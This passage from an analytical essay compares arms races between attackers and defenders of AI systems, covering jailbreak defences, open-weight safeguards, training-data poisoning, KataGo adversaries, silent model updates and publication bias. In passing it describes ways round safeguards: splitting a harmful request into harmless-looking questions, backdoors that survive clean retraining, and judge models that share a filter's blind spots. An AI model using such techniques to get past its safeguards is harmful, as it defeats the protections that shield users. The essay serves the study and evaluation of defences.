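Comparing published jailbreak defences with open-weight safeguards best separates the effect of patchability from the effect of who moves last. A company could update a filter on its own servers but not a model that people have already downloaded. Nasr's team and Qi's team both attacked fixed versions, though, so the attacker moved last in both cases. The ability to patch made no difference because no defender used it, and both teams broke the defences they tested.

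The rule works less well for altered training data. A company that trains on photos altered with Fawkes and one that trains on a malicious poisoner's web pages both move last. The first company can run Fawkes itself and train on the altered photos, but a malicious poisoner doesn't publish a tool or reveal the trigger, and the backdoor may survive later training on clean data. Moving last seems to help mainly when the last mover knows what the other side did.

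### Automatic attacks and clear measures of success

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacking and defending language models is in a worse state than research on image classifiers ever was. They say the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, which has little to do with patching.

Researchers have to decide which attacks on a chatbot should count, as well as which of its answers are harmful. If someone supplies a harmful passage and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot may produce harmful text, but this shows nothing new about its weaknesses.

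Automated attacks are weaker on text because it comes in separate words, which an attacker can't adjust by tiny amounts like the colours in a photo. This also hurts defenders. Without an automatic way to produce the strongest attacks, they can't train a model against them, so they train against attacks that someone has already found.

Evaluation errors can be hard to notice. Suppose a developer uses one language model to filter a chatbot's answers, and a tester uses a similar model to judge whether any harmful answers got through. The two models will tend to miss the same harmful answers, so the defence can get a nearly perfect score while letting those answers through.

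Patching differed little between image classifiers and published jailbreak defences, because researchers in both fields mostly published a defence and moved on. But image researchers had AutoAttack from 2020, and few results on their main leaderboard changed much when someone tried a stronger attack. A tester of jailbreak defences who relied on Nasr's automated search alone would have passed defences that people could beat. A good automatic attack therefore explains better than patchability why verdicts on image defences became more stable.

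KataGo and Fable 5 are the best pair of cases to compare for the effect of a clear measure. Both developers could retrain a model against a reported attack and distribute the result. Everyone agrees on who won a game of Go, and Wu and the attackers did not dispute which repairs had failed. Anthropic and US officials knew of the same bypass of Fable 5 but disagreed about whether it was dangerous.

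KataGo also shows the limits of both explanations, because the arms race didn't converge even though the attackers had an automatic method and an exact score. These conditions help researchers learn quickly whether a defence works, which reduces false security, but they don't help anyone build a defence that lasts.

### Whether defences for language models are improving

Rando's team answer several objections to their gloomy view, including that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real ones. The team accept that demonstrating a real danger is worthwhile even if nobody can measure it exactly. But for scientific progress they recommend narrow, well-defined problems, because, they argue, a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving vaguer ones.

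Others argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because an image classifier must tell cats from dogs, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers in every context. The team reply that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that an attacker can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Some newer defences monitor a model's internal signals for signs of harm, but later attacks defeated similar detectors for images.

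A more practical objection is that layers of filters and some secrecy may reduce the risk enough, even if each layer is imperfect. Rando and colleagues agree that this approach has protected users, but they worry that a complicated, secret system is harder for outsiders to test. They cite earlier cases in computer security where keeping researchers out led to serious breaches.

The last objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. The team answers that developers have reduced ordinary failures much more than the worst ones, and that most models still produce harmful answers under attack. Their evidence on this point is now somewhat dated. The UK AI Security Institute has needed more expert time to find some jailbreaks, which is evidence about the worst case because it measures a skilled attacker's effort. The worst failures of the best-defended systems now take more effort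 to produce, but those systems are still not safe in the worst case.

### Silent updates

Unannounced updates to hosted models also make progress hard to measure. Rando et al. add that a user's prompt may pass through several filters and other processing steps that outsiders can't see.

Suppose an attack works 40 percent of the time in March and 10 percent in June. The company may have made the model more robust, or it may have added a filter that recognises the tester's prompts. It may even have made an unrelated change that happened to block the attack. The tester could find out by trying new attacks on both versions, but the March version is no longer available.

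Go researchers can make this comparison because old KataGo networks remain available. Tseng's team made it with their ninth adversary and learned that some earlier attacks of theirs had been weak. Researchers can also return to the original file of an open-weight model years later.

A company could avoid much of the problem by keeping old versions, with their filters, available to a few outside testers and recording the date of each change. Because the old versions have known weaknesses, this would carry some risk, but far less than releasing them to the public.

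### What patches cost legitimate users

Defenders may also fail to settle a contest because the patches that work would make the system worse at its ordinary task. Adversarial training, for example, made Madry's network less accurate on ordinary photos. But Wu's light retraining put little of KataGo's ordinary play at risk, and new adversaries still kept beating the retrained program. This suggests that lost performance is not the main obstacle.

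How strong a defence companies choose may depend more on how many requests it refuses than on patchability. Anthropic's first classifier prototype held out against testers but refused too much to be practical, and participants in a public challenge soon beat a more permissive version. The attackers and the rules differed between the two tests, so the extra refusals may not explain the whole difference. Still, a company can usually make a model more secure by refusing more requests, up to withdrawing the model altogether, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

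### What publication histories leave out

Seven cases are too few to choose confidently among six explanations, including patchability. Even if each explanation were simply present or absent, there would be 64 combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven. Some explanations also occur together. People who download a model have a fixed copy, move last and can edit its weights, so we cannot tell from open-weight models which of these matters most.

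The published record probably makes defences look worse than they are, because a successful attack makes a better paper than a failed one. Suppose researchers seriously attack 40 defences and break half of them. If they publish 90 percent of the successful attacks and 10 percent of the failed attacks, readers will see 18 broken defences and two survivors, and may conclude that nine in ten defences fail.

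Researchers sometimes report failed attacks alongside successful ones. Those who used GLM 5.3 against Firefox could not reproduce the attack on Chrome after spending about $100,000, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news summary. If they had tried only Chrome, they might not have published a paper. Tramèr's team reduced this problem by committing to their list of 13 defences in advance.

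A small group of people also carried out many of the successful attacks. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote important attack papers in five of the seven cases, all except KataGo and Fable 5. Tom Tseng and Kellin Pelrine attacked KataGo and later helped test open-weight models. Rando, Carlini and Florian Tramèr wrote the pessimistic paper on language models with Jie Zhang and cite several of their own attacks in it as evidence.

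Because the attackers overlap, the seven cases are not independent tests. Similar verdicts may partly reflect the same people's choice of targets and their idea of what counts as a break. Their skill also affects the dates, because a defence that Carlini examines may be broken in days while an equally weak one goes unchallenged for years. The overlap doesn't make the attacks wrong, since many came with code that others could run, and some defenders confirmed the results.

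A long quiet period after release can therefore be weak evidence that a system is secure. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) found a "honeymoon effect" in ordinary software, where the time from release to the first previously unknown flaw was considerably longer than the time from the first flaw to the second. Attackers may need time to learn a new program before they can find flaws in it quickly. If the same is true of AI systems, the 15 months before anyone published a serious attack on Glaze may reflect how long people took to start looking and learn how it worked, rather than how well it protected pictures.
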